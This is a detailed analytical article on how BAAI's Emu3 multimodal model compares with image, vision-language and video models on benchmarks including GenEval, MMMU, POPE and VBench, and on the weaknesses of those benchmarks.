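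People passed 56.6 percent of SDXL's images, close to GenEval's 53.5 percent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, people passed 93.1 percent and GenEval only 75.4 percent. Kamath and colleagues call this growing error "benchmark drift". GenEval's detector was trained on MSCOCO photographs, which usually show a dining table from above with chairs or people around it, so it can miss a correctly drawn table in a newer model's style. The position rule also causes errors. If an image correctly shows a suitcase under a table, the objects' bounding boxes overlap so much that GenEval will probably fail it.

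Kamath and colleagues did not have people rate Emu3's images, so the size of GenEval's error on Emu3 is unknown. For the two diffusion models closest to it in age, FLUX.1 [dev] and SD3.5-large, GenEval's scores on the original prompts were about 10 and 7 points too low. A similar correction would put Emu3 at roughly 61 to 64, ahead of SDXL's 56.6. This estimate is speculative, because the error depends on what a model's images look like, not on when it was released. Still, Emu3 could be better than SDXL even though their automatic scores are tied.

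Close scores between newer models are no more reliable as a guide to human judgment. With rewritten prompts, SD3-medium and FLUX.1 [dev] were only 0.4 points apart on GenEval, but people rated FLUX.1 [dev] 9.4 points higher. Emu3 and DALL-E 3 are one point apart, but people could favor either one by a similar margin.

Developers can also tune their models to fixed prompts. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) proposes continually generating new prompts to reduce this problem, though it still recommends human evaluation for the finer points of image quality. There is no sign that BAAI tuned Emu3 to GenEval, and its score of 0.54 would be low for a model tuned that way.

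### A hundred prompts and three raters

BAAI ran a human evaluation, partly because it didn't consider the automatic scores conclusive. It collected 100 prompts from users and combined three raters' scores for visual quality and prompt following into one weighted score. Wang and colleagues report that Emu3 beat SDXL and was on par with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5.2.

The preprint doesn't give the weights or the level of agreement between raters. Such gaps were common in text-to-image research, where a survey in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) had found problems with the reliability and transparency of human evaluations.

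*Alchemist* (2025), a paper on training data for image generators, used a simpler design. Three professional assessors compared two images for each prompt, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers then used a two-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two models were really equal. With 100 prompts and no ties, one model has to win at least 61 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The chance that the better model wins that many depends on how much better it really is.

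| Share of all prompts on which people would prefer the better model | Chance that a test with 100 prompts detects the difference |
|---|---|
| 55 percent | 13 percent |
| 60 percent | 46 percent |
| 65 percent | 83 percent |
| 70 percent | 98 percent |

If people preferred DALL-E 3 on 60 percent of all possible prompts, a test of 100 prompts would miss the difference more often than not. Detecting a 55 percent preference four times out of five would take nearly 800 prompts. Extra raters make the result for each prompt more reliable, but they don't replace extra prompts, because a model may be good at the particular hundred that BAAI chose.

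Because BAAI's raters gave scores instead of picking a winner, its evaluation was probably somewhat more sensitive than the table implies. Even so, "on par with DALL-E 3" is best read as "not obviously better or worse". The win over SDXL is more informative because the raters did see a difference, but without a margin of error it is unclear how easily chance could have produced that difference.

Despite these limits, the human evaluation is the best evidence that Emu3's pictures were better than SDXL's. The preprint describes no GPT-4V rewriting for this evaluation, and people judged how the images looked, which GenEval does not measure.

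### Why preference tuning lowered most scores

Direct preference optimization made Emu3 worse on nearly every automatic measure. Its GenEval score fell by two points with either set of prompts, all its T2I-CompBench scores fell, and its FID rose from 12.8 to 19.3. Only its DPG-Bench score improved, by one point. Yet Wang and colleagues report that human raters found both the visual quality and the prompt following better.

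The training objective helps explain this. For each prompt p, BAAI had a preferred image x⁺ and a rejected one x⁻. The standard DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺|p) / π₀(x⁺|p)) − log(π(x⁻|p) / π₀(x⁻|p)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being tuned assigns to an image, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred image becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. BAAI combined this loss with the ordinary next-token loss.

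The method suits Emu3 because the model generates an image token by token, so it can calculate the image's probability exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion model has to approximate that probability. BAAI saved the original tokens of every candidate image for this step, since converting the image back into tokens could have produced slightly different ones.

But the loss contains only the raters' overall choice. If two candidates both show the right number of dogs and raters choose the one with better lighting, the model learns about lighting. If they choose a prettier image with one dog too many, the model may even learn to draw the wrong number. Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation, saying that their preference data emphasized overall aesthetic quality, which the automatic evaluators don't measure.

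Preference tuning pushes a model toward the kind of picture people like, which accounts for the small losses on GenEval and T2I-CompBench. It also makes the output less varied and less like a collection of snapshots, which probably explains some of the large change in FID. The gain on DPG-Bench is consistent with this, since most of it came from questions about the image as a whole and from a miscellaneous category, while the scores for objects, attributes and relations hardly moved.

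Wang and colleagues tested Emu3 at 512 × 512 pixels but Emu3-DPO at 720 × 720. Some of the differences between the two may therefore come from resolution rather than preference tuning, a possibility they don't discuss.

BAAI tuned Emu3 and ran its human evaluation on almost the same criteria, with three voters per prompt both times. An improvement on those criteria shows that the tuning worked, but not that people with different tastes would find the images better.

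### The comparison with FLUX.1 [dev]

Press reports of the *Nature* article place Emu3 close to FLUX.1 [dev], a diffusion model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. This would be more impressive than beating SDXL, because FLUX.1 [dev] was among the best open image models when the preprint appeared. The preprint's benchmark tables leave out FLUX.1 [dev].

The comparison is most likely based on GenEval. *Lumina-Image 2.0* (2025), a paper on another diffusion model, lists FLUX.1 [dev] at 0.67 on GenEval and 84.0 on DPG-Bench. Emu3 came close on GenEval, scoring 0.66 with rewritten prompts, but trailed FLUX.1 [dev] by 3.4 points on DPG-Bench, or 2.4 after preference tuning.

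The GenEval match also probably depends on comparing Emu3's score on rewritten prompts with FLUX.1 [dev]'s score on original ones. Kamath and colleagues measured FLUX.1 [dev] at 62.9 on the original prompts and 79.6 on rewritten ones. The 0.67 reported for FLUX.1 [dev] is much nearer to the first, so it most likely comes from the original prompts. If so, Emu3 was 9 to 13 points behind on those prompts, depending on which FLUX.1 [dev] measurement is used. The four-point difference between the measurements shows how much a score can depend on a laboratory's settings. With rewriting for both models, Emu3 was about 14 points behind, although the rewritten prompts were not the same.

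Human judgments would probably not bring Emu3 level with FLUX.1 [dev]. People passed 95.3 percent of the images FLUX.1 [dev] made from rewritten prompts, nearly 16 points above its GenEval score. For Emu3 to match that, its own GenEval score would have to be too low by almost twice as much, a larger underestimate than Kamath and colleagues found for any model.

Emu3 can reasonably be called close to FLUX.1 [dev] on DPG-Bench, if a gap of two or three points counts as close. On GenEval, this is true only when Emu3's prompts are rewritten and FLUX.1 [dev]'s are not.

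### Image generators in late 2026

Newer generators have since surpassed all of these models. Hu and colleagues report that recent generators score about 0.90 on GenEval, up from a best score of 0.61 when the benchmark appeared in 2023. The benchmark is nearly saturated by human judgment, since people passed 96.7 percent of the images Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from rewritten prompts.

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to restore some difficulty. A typical prompt requests four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, and an image passes only if every part is right. By human judgment, SDXL succeeded on 4.3 percent of the prompts, SD3-medium on 14.0 percent and FLUX.1 [dev] on 15.3 percent. The best result, from Qwen-Image with rewriting, was 35.8 percent. SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev] are less than ten points apart on GenEval's original prompts, but FLUX.1 [dev] succeeded more than three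 times as often on GenEval 2, so a GenEval score near SDXL's indicates little about how a model handles harder requests.

Public preference rankings are now the most common way to compare leading image generators. Artificial Analysis shows people two images made from the same prompt and converts their choices into Elo ratings. Fernandez (2026), in *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led at the end of October 2026 with 1,222 points, though the ranking did not cover Midjourney's latest version properly. HiDream-O1-Image, the open 8-billion-parameter model from May, had 1,187 according to 雷峰网. A 35-point lead means winning about 55 percent of direct comparisons under the standard Elo formula. The ratings are from different months, so the comparison is rough, but the best open model of the spring doesn't seem to have been far behind.

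There is no longer a clear winner among the leading image models. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with a Google model in four tests, and neither won all four. Rebules's *Best AI Image Models 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which thirteen production professionals judged images from several leading models. In that trial, OpenAI's older GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage in direct comparisons with them.

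Models still score differently on harder prompts. Hu and colleagues wrote 801 such prompts, with requirements such as exact counts, correct reflections and a compass needle that points at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among dedicated image generators, meeting every requirement on 23.9 percent of the tasks it was scored on, compared with 15.1 percent for Seedream 5.0 Pro and 14.9 percent for GPT-Image-2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model BAAI compared Emu3.5 with in 2025, reached 5.5 percent.

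GPT-6 Astra did better than any of them, with 40.5 percent. It wrote a program to draw each picture instead of generating the image directly. Its pictures followed the instructions more exactly than GPT-Image-2.5's but scored lower for looks, 4.61 against 5.51 out of 10.

The models from Emu3's time are near the bottom of this list. FLUX.1 [dev] scored 3.5 percent, and the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, released a month after the Emu3 preprint, scored 1.3 percent. Hu and colleagues warn that their test doesn't distinguish well between weaker models, so these two scores shouldn't be used to rank them. The scores do show that the best generators are now far better than the diffusion models that were already ahead of Emu3 in 2024.

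## Image-text understanding: Emu3 against encoder-based models

Emu3 answered questions about images roughly as well as LLaVA-1.6-7B, BAAI's main baseline for this task. BAAI reported a higher average for Emu3 across twelve benchmarks, but the lead was only 0.4 points out of 100. Correcting a score that BAAI probably copied from the wrong version of a test eliminates that lead. Several encoder-based models of about the same size did much better than both, and they were already public in September 2024.

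### The fifteen benchmarks

The *Emu3* preprint reports scores on fifteen benchmarks, six of which test whether a model can read text, charts and diagrams. These six cover photographs with writing in them (TextVQA), scanned documents (DocVQA), infographics (InfoVQA), charts (ChartQA), school science diagrams (AI2D) and a mix of text-recognition tasks (OCRBench). In one example from the preprint, Emu3 was given a food-chain diagram and a multiple-choice question about what would happen if the phytoplankton decreased. It chose the answer that there would be fewer fish.

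Another six benchmarks consist of general questions, mostly about ordinary photographs. For a photograph of a street, the question might be what color the car next to the bus is. VQAv2 and GQA require answers of a word or two, SEEDBench and MMBench are multiple-choice, and RealWorldQA is about everyday physical scenes. MM-Vet allows free-form answers, which a language model grades.

POPE tests for object hallucination, a model's tendency to report objects that aren't in the picture. Its questions all follow the pattern of "Is there a motorcycle in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is "no".

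ScienceQA also requires school-level subject knowledge, and MMMU requires college-level knowledge. A sample question in *MMMU* (2024) requires identifying the cause of a finding in the left breast from three MRI views.

According to the preprint, a dagger in the table means the model had trained on images from a related training set. OCRBench scores are out of 1,000, so dividing them by ten puts them on the same scale as the other scores.

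| Group | Benchmark | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, charts and diagrams | OCRBench | 68.7 | 53.2 | +15.5 |
| | ChartQA | 68.6† | 54.8† | +13.8 |
| | InfoVQA | 43.8† | 37.1 | +6.7 |
| | AI2D | 70.0† | 66.6† | +3.4 |
| | DocVQA | 76.3† | 74.4† | +1.9 |
| | TextVQA | 64.7 | 64.9 | −0.2 |
| General questions | SEEDBench | 68.2 | 64.7 | +3.5 |
| | RealWorldQA | 57.4 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
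| | GQA | 60.3† | 64.2† | −3.9 |
| | MM-Vet | 37.2 | 43.9 | −6.7 |
| | VQAv2 | 75.1† | 81.8† | −6.7 |
| | MMBench | 58.5 | 67.4 | −8.9 |
| Object hallucination | POPE | 85.2 | 86.5 | −1.3 |
| Subject knowledge | ScienceQA | 89.2† | 70.2 | +19.0 |
| | MMMU | 31.6 | 35.1 | −3.5 |

Emu3 scored almost 7 points higher on average than LLaVA-1.6 on questions about text, charts and diagrams, but almost 4 points lower on general questions.

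Resolution probably explains part of Emu3's advantage in reading. Emu3 took images of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels, more than twice as many pixels as LLaVA-1.6's maximum of 672 × 672, and small print is easier to read in a larger image. BAAI had also gathered millions of images for understanding tasks, including charts, tables and pages of text. However, the higher resolution required more computation. *EVEv2* (2025), a paper on a later model without an image encoder, reports that a large picture takes up to about 16,000 tokens in Emu3 and at most 2,880 in LLaVA-1.6.

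The OCRBench score also shows that the detail lost in Emu3's tokenizer wasn't enough to stop the model from reading.

The weaker results on general questions are harder to explain. Emu3 was trained from scratch and may have had less knowledge than LLaVA-1.6. Answer format is another possible cause. *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (Diao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model EVE, which also works without an image encoder, had trouble answering with just an option letter or a plain yes or no. Emu3 may have had some of the same trouble on MMBench, but it did well on SEEDBench and ScienceQA, which are also multiple-choice.

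### The average over twelve benchmarks

BAAI's headline chart uses the average of twelve benchmarks, excluding ScienceQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA. Calculated from the scores in the preprint's table, that average is 62.1 for Emu3 and 61.7 for LLaVA-1.6.

Emu3 beats LLaVA-1.6 on four of the twelve benchmarks (OCRBench, ChartQA, SEEDBench and AI2D) and trails on the other eight. Its average is higher because its leads on OCRBench and ChartQA are very large. If BAAI had left out either of those two, LLaVA-1.6's average would have been about a point higher than Emu3's.

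Emu3's lead on SEEDBench is doubtful. BAAI's column is for the benchmark's image questions, but the full benchmark also includes video questions. LLaVA's developers reported 70.2 for LLaVA-1.6-7B on the image questions, not the 64.7 in BAAI's table.

The lower figure appears in the paper by Diao and colleagues, in a column labeled simply "SEED". The same column lists 56.8 for EVE, while *EVEv2* gives EVE 64.6 on the image questions. Both older figures therefore seem to cover the whole benchmark, though BAAI lists them in its image-only column. This was probably an honest mistake, since three of the six people who wrote the EVE paper also worked on Emu3, and the mix-up made their own earlier model look worse too.

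Using 70.2 as LLaVA-1.6's SEEDBench score raises its average to 62.2, 0.1 points above Emu3's. Emu3 would then lead on three of the twelve benchmarks. The difference in averages is too small to be meaningful, so the two models are effectively tied overall.

### Other averages and training-data overlap

BAAI could have averaged the scores in other ways. Of the averages below, BAAI published only the twelve-benchmark comparison, and the rest are recalculated from the preprint's scores. The last column uses LLaVA-1.6's image-only score for SEEDBench.

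| Benchmarks in the average | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI's twelve | 62.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| All fifteen | 63.7 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| All except ScienceQA and InfoVQA | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| The eight with no dagger for either model | 58.9 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| BAAI's twelve without OCRBench and ChartQA | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.8 |

The average over all fifteen benchmarks is the most favorable to Emu3. It weights reading heavily, with six of the fifteen scores, and includes ScienceQA, where Emu3 has its largest lead. BAAI deserves some credit for not using this average in its headline comparison, which left out three benchmarks, all of which Emu3 led.

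ScienceQA and InfoVQA, the two benchmarks where only Emu3 has a dagger, account for most of that larger lead and about four fifths of Emu3's total advantage over the fifteen. A dagger means that the model trained on pictures from the same collection as the benchmark's, often with similar questions, so it could learn what the pictures look like and what kind of answer to give. It doesn't mean that the model saw the test questions. Such training is ordinary practice, but it makes a comparison with a model that lacked it less informative.

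The average over the eight benchmarks without a dagger avoids this problem, and LLaVA-1.6 scores slightly higher on it. This average is probably the best guide to how the models handle unfamiliar kinds of questions. But it has its own bias, because it excludes ChartQA and most of the other reading tests, where Emu3 was strong. It also excludes VQAv2 and GQA, where LLaVA-1.6 was strong.

The daggers may be incomplete. LLaVA-1.6's developers removed the TextCaps dataset from their training data because it uses the same training images as TextVQA. TextCaps is part of the LLaVA-OneVision data from which BAAI sampled Emu3's question-answer pairs. BAAI doesn't list which pairs it took, so Emu3 may have trained on TextVQA's images even though its TextVQA score has no dagger. The effect on the averages would be small, since the two models' TextVQA scores are almost equal.

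An average can also hide differences that matter to a user. Emu3's average is well within 3 points of LLaVA-1.6's, close enough to count as comparable, but Emu3 trails by more than 3 points on five of BAAI's twelve benchmarks: MMBench, MM-Vet, VQAv2, GQA and MMMU. Emu3 was the better choice for reading charts, and LLaVA-1.6 for general questions about photographs.

### Stronger models from 2024

BAAI compared Emu3 with one of the weaker versions of LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model built on the language model Vicuna. LLaVA's developers had also released a version of about the same size built on Mistral. By their own figures, it outscored the Vicuna version on eight of the nine benchmarks they share with BAAI's table. On MM-Vet, the Mistral version scored 47.3, compared with 43.9 for the Vicuna version and 37.2 for Emu3. By May 2024, LLaVA's developers had posted that newer language models,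 such as Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5, could improve the system further.

The most important omission is LLaVA-OneVision, which came out in August 2024 and joins the language model Qwen-2 to an image encoder called SigLIP. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, report scores for its 7-billion-parameter version on ten of the fifteen benchmarks in the Emu3 preprint, and it beat Emu3 on all ten. They also list InternVL2-8B, another encoder-based model, which did slightly better still.

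| Benchmark | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 68.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA | 76.3 | 74.4 | 87.5 | 91.6 |
| InfoVQA | 43.8 | 37.1 | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| AI2D | 70.0 | 66.6 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| SEEDBench (images) | 68.2 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 57.4 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| MM-Vet | 37.2 | 43.9 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MMBench | 58.5 | 67.4 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
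| ScienceQA | 89.2 | 70.2 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MMMU | 31.6 | 35.1 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Average of the ten | 60.1 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

(The averages are recalculations. Laboratories don't always test on exactly the same questions or with the same instructions, so gaps of a point or two mean little here.)

Emu3 scored on average about 2 points higher than LLaVA-1.6 on these ten benchmarks but 14 lower than LLaVA-OneVision. It trailed LLaVA-OneVision least on ScienceQA and SEEDBench, by about 7 points, and most on InfoVQA, by 25. LLaVA-OneVision was therefore much better even at reading text in images, which was Emu3's strength relative to LLaVA-1.6.

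Li and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth of Emu3's size. Emu3 beat it on all ten benchmarks, but by less than 3 points on four of them. On MMMU, Emu3 scored 31.6 and the smaller model scored 31.4.

Emu3 is also more directly comparable with LLaVA-OneVision than with LLaVA-1.6 in one respect, because the two models shared some of their question-answer data. Li and colleagues had collected 3.2 million single-image examples for LLaVA-OneVision, more than four times LLaVA-1.6's 760,000. About a fifth concerned documents, charts and screens. This newer data may have contributed to Emu3's good reading scores against LLaVA-1.6. It can't account for LLaVA-OneVision's lead over Emu3, because both models learned from the same collection, although BAAI used only part of it.

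LLaVA-OneVision was the better finished model, but its image encoder may not be the reason, because it had other advantages over Emu3, including a much stronger language model to start from.

LLaVA-OneVision was new at the time, but its scores were already published, so adding it to the table would have taken no new experiments. The table also omits strong models from earlier in the year. One was Cambrian, which had similar parts and beat Emu3 on eight of the nine benchmarks that *EVEv2* lists for both, all except ScienceQA. A version of InternVL-1.5 with 2.2 billion parameters, about a quarter of Emu3's size, beat Emu3 on eight of eleven benchmarks.

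MMMU offers the widest comparison, because Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tested many models that were available that month.

| Model | MMMU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 35.3 |
| Emu3 (from the preprint) | 31.6 |
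| Always choosing the most frequent answer | 26.8 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 |

On MMMU, Emu3 scored less than 5 points above what a model would get by always choosing the most frequent answer. LLaVA-1.6 wasn't much better, and the difference between the two could be chance. MMMU scores normally come from a validation set of 900 questions. If both models were tested on that many questions and their answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the gap in the preprint runs from about 8 points in LLaVA-1.6's favor to 1 point in Emu3's. Qwen2-VL-7B was more than 22 points ahead of Emu3, a gap too large to be chance.

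Emu3 beat LLaVA-1.5, from October 2023, on ten of the fifteen benchmarks in the preprint. In image understanding, it roughly matched the encoder-based models of the winter of 2023–24, which put it at least eight months behind the best open models of its size.

### Emu3 among encoder-free models

Emu3 compares better with other encoder-free models, which have no separately pretrained network for processing images. The ones in Wang and colleagues' table are Fuyu, Chameleon, Show-o and EVE. *EVEv2* adds newer models, and its figures allow a comparison on six of the benchmarks.

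| Model | MMBench | SEEDBench (images) | TextVQA | ChartQA | AI2D | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 31.1 | 30.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 46.0 | 25.4 |
| EVE-7B | 52.3 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| Emu3 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 31.6 |
| Mono-InternVL | 65.5 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 33.7 |
| EVEv2.0 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 39.3 |

Chameleon, the other next-token model in this table that uses image tokens, could hardly read text in pictures. Emu3 scored 60 points higher on TextVQA and 66 points higher on ChartQA. These scores are strong evidence that a model of this kind can keep enough of the image to answer detailed questions about it, which it was reasonable to doubt before Emu3.

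EVE was a more serious competitor. It passes image patches to a language model as continuous numbers, without matching each one to an entry in a list. Emu3 beat it on most benchmarks, though EVE scored higher on VQAv2 (78.6 to 75.1) and GQA (62.6 to 60.3). Diao and colleagues built EVE on Vicuna and trained it to produce features like CLIP's. The finished model runs without CLIP, but some of its visual ability comes from that training. Emu3 had neither a pretrained language model nor CLIP as a teacher, which makes its results more impressive as a test of the method.

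Emu3 ranked near the top of this group until later models overtook it. Mono-InternVL, from October 2024, beat it on seven of ten shared benchmarks with only 1.8 billion parameters active at a time. EVEv2.0, from February 2025, beat it on all twelve shared benchmarks, using at most 2,500 tokens per image.

*EVEv2* attributes its model's advantage over Emu3 and Chameleon partly to how the model takes in images, which avoids the information loss of converting them to a fixed set of tokens. That may be right, but EVEv2.0 also started from Qwen2.5, a strong language model, and the scores can't show how much each factor contributed. As a trade-off, EVEv2.0 only answers questions and doesn't generate images.

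### Errors in the benchmarks

Some of these benchmarks are imperfect measures of vision. Yue and colleagues found that language models could answer some MMMU questions without seeing the picture. One question required labeling the five stages of a viral infection in a figure. Llama-3-70B, which can't process images, replied that it couldn't see the figure but chose the right option because only one option listed the stages in the usual order.

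To build the harder benchmark MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues gave the questions to four language models without the pictures, ten times each. They dropped questions that at least three models got right more than half the time. They then increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, and made a second version of each question as a photograph or screenshot, so that models also had to read the question from the image.

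LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 35.3 on MMMU to 19.4 with ten options and 14.6 with screenshots, where random guessing gives about 12. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 48.8 to 29.5 and 18.7. Yue and colleagues didn't test Emu3, but its lower MMMU score suggests that it would also have scored close to guessing. The gap between Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 on MMMU may therefore reflect their language training more than their ability to interpret images.

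Many of POPE's official answers are wrong. Its questions use 500 photographs from MSCOCO, and the answers come from people's labels of the objects in them. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck every label. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 percent and 4.3 percent of the "no" answers. In some cases the original labelers had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli.

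Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored seventeen models again. POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines how often a model's "yes" is right with how many of the objects it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
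| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Vicuna) | 88.8 | 10 | 91.1 | 11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 87.9 | 13 | 92.8 | 5 |

LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.9 points below LLaVA-1.6 with the original labels and 1.7 points above it with the corrected ones. It answered "yes" less often than LLaVA-1.6, and because the original labels listed some absent objects as present, some of its correct "no" answers had counted as errors.

Label errors in POPE matter for Emu3 because it trailed LLaVA-1.6 on the benchmark by only 1.3 points. Correcting them could reverse that gap or widen it, depending on how often Emu3 answers "yes", which the preprint doesn't report. LLaVA-1.6's score also varies by more than the gap, from 86.5 in the preprint to 88.8 in Neuhaus and Hein's test with the original labels. The two models are therefore best treated as tied on object hallucination.

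These faults explain little of the gap between Emu3 and the stronger models of 2024. A few wrong labels can change the order of two models that are a point apart, but Emu3 trailed by 22 points on MMBench and 25 on InfoVQA.

### Vision-language models in late 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, the best vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, now answer 89 percent of questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon answers 88 percent. When MMMU-Pro appeared in September 2024, GPT-4o scored 54.0 percent on the ten-option questions and 49.7 percent on questions shown as screenshots.

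These scores are also above the estimates for human experts. Yue and colleagues used experts' results on the original MMMU to estimate that they would score between 73.0 and 85.4 percent on MMMU-Pro. The comparison is only approximate because they didn't have people take the new test.

MMMU-Pro no longer distinguishes well between the leading models. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a separate leaderboard dated September 1, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6 percent, but the next seven models scored within 2.4 points of it. Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

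Many of the remaining errors on POPE come from faults in the benchmark. *SpecLook* (November 2026), a paper on a system that decides where in an image to look more closely, examined 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong, all given after a single look at the image. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were on questions too ambiguous to count, and 56 were real errors.

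## Video generation: Emu3 against video diffusion models

Emu3 came fifth of the fourteen video generators that BAAI compared on VBench, an automatic benchmark for video. It scored 80.96 out of 100, and its main baseline, Open-Sora 1.2, scored 79.76. That lead depends on Emu3's score for motion, which was the highest of the fourteen. Emu3 scored lowest for showing people do what the prompt asked, but under VBench's formula this lowered its total much less than the motion score raised it. Before scoring, BAAI also ran Emu3's videos through two extra networks that steadied and sharpened them.

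### How VBench scores a video

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides video quality into sixteen dimensions. Seven concern how the video looks, regardless of the prompt: whether the subject stays the same, whether the background does, whether the picture flickers, how smoothly things move, whether they move much ("dynamic degree"), how attractive the frames are, and how free they are of faults such as blur. The other nine concern whether the video matches the prompt: the kind of object, the presence of several objects at once, colors, positions, human actions, scene, visual style, camera movement, and overall agreement with the text. The full test has 946 prompts, and researchers usually generate five videos for each, as *NOVA* (2026), a paper on speeding up video diffusion models, did.

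Subject consistency measures whether, say, a cow remains the same cow throughout. An image network called DINO turns each frame into a list of numbers, and software compares every frame with the first one and with the one just before it:

S = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ ½ (d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ)

T is the number of frames, the sum runs from the second frame to the last, and dₜ is the feature vector for frame t, scaled to length one. Each product is 1 if its two frames have the same features, so a frozen video gets a perfect score.

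To measure motion smoothness, the software removes every second frame and uses another network to predict the missing frames from their neighbors. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the real frames, so a frozen video also scores well.

The human-action test has 100 prompts, each naming an action such as barbecuing, and a video classifier checks whether the person in the video is doing it. For the scene test, a captioning model describes the setting and software compares the description with the prompt, so a video of a river fails if the prompt asks for an ocean.

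Dynamic degree is the percentage of a model's videos that are not static. Huang and colleagues included it because some models made nearly static clips even when the prompt described movement, which gave those models an unfair advantage on consistency. A network called RAFT estimates the optical flow, meaning how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The software averages the largest 5 percent of these movements and uses the result to label each video static or not.

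VBench then rescales each score between a fixed minimum and maximum, averages the two groups separately and combines them:

Total = (4 × Quality + Semantic) / 5

In VBench's total score, perceptual quality counts four times as much as semantic accuracy, as *M4V* (2025), a paper on another video generator, points out. Within the quality group, dynamic degree has half the weight of each other dimension. Applying these rules to Open-Sora 1.2's sixteen scores on VBench's leaderboard gives its published total of 79.76.

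Dynamic degree affects the total more than any single object, action or scene score, despite its half weight, because it is one of seven dimensions that share 80 percent of the total, while the other nine share 20 percent. Ten extra points of dynamic degree add 0.62 to a model's total, compared with 0.22 for human action and 0.27 for scene. A model that failed every human-action prompt would finish only 2.2 points lower than one that passed them all.

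Huang and colleagues warned against reducing video quality to one number, because it can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses and because people want different things from a video. The leaderboard still includes a total score, which BAAI used for its headline comparison.

### Emu3's place among the fourteen

The *Emu3* preprint gives these scores. The last column, a recalculation, is what remains of each total after subtracting the points from dynamic degree.

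| Model | Total | Dynamic degree | Human action | Scene | Total without dynamic degree's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 82.32 | 60.14 | 96.4 | 54.57 | 78.6 |
| Kling (July 2024) | 81.85 | 46.94 | 93.4 | 50.86 | 79.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 70.97 | 99.4 | 53.20 | 77.2 |
| T2V-Turbo | 81.01 | 49.17 | 95.2 | 55.58 | 78.0 |
| Emu3 | 80.96 | 79.27 | 77.71 | 37.11 | 76.1 |
| Pika | 80.69 | 47.50 | 86.2 | 49.83 | 77.8 |
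| Gen-2 | 80.58 | 18.89 | 89.2 | 48.91 | 79.4 |
| VideoCrafter-2.0 | 80.44 | 42.50 | 95.0 | 55.29 | 77.8 |
| AnimateDiff-V2 | 80.27 | 40.83 | 92.6 | 50.19 | 77.8 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 79.76 | 42.39 | 91.2 | 42.44 | 77.2 |
| Show-1 | 78.93 | 44.44 | 95.6 | 47.03 | 76.2 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.1 | 78.00 | 47.72 | 86.8 | 27.17 | 75.1 |
| LaVie | 77.08 | 49.72 | 96.8 | 52.69 | 74.0 |
| ModelScope | 75.75 | 66.39 | 92.4 | 39.26 | 71.7 |

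Emu3 scored 68.73 on spatial relationships, second only to Kling. This fits its good results for object positions in still images when the prompt is detailed. Its scene score was the second lowest, after Open-Sora-Plan's.

Emu3's fifth place is uncertain because a model's VBench total can change with the settings used to run it. The leaderboard lists CogVideoX-2B, a smaller relative of CogVideoX-5B, twice under different settings, with totals of 80.91 and 81.55. If Emu3's total could vary as much, it could have finished anywhere from fourth to eighth.

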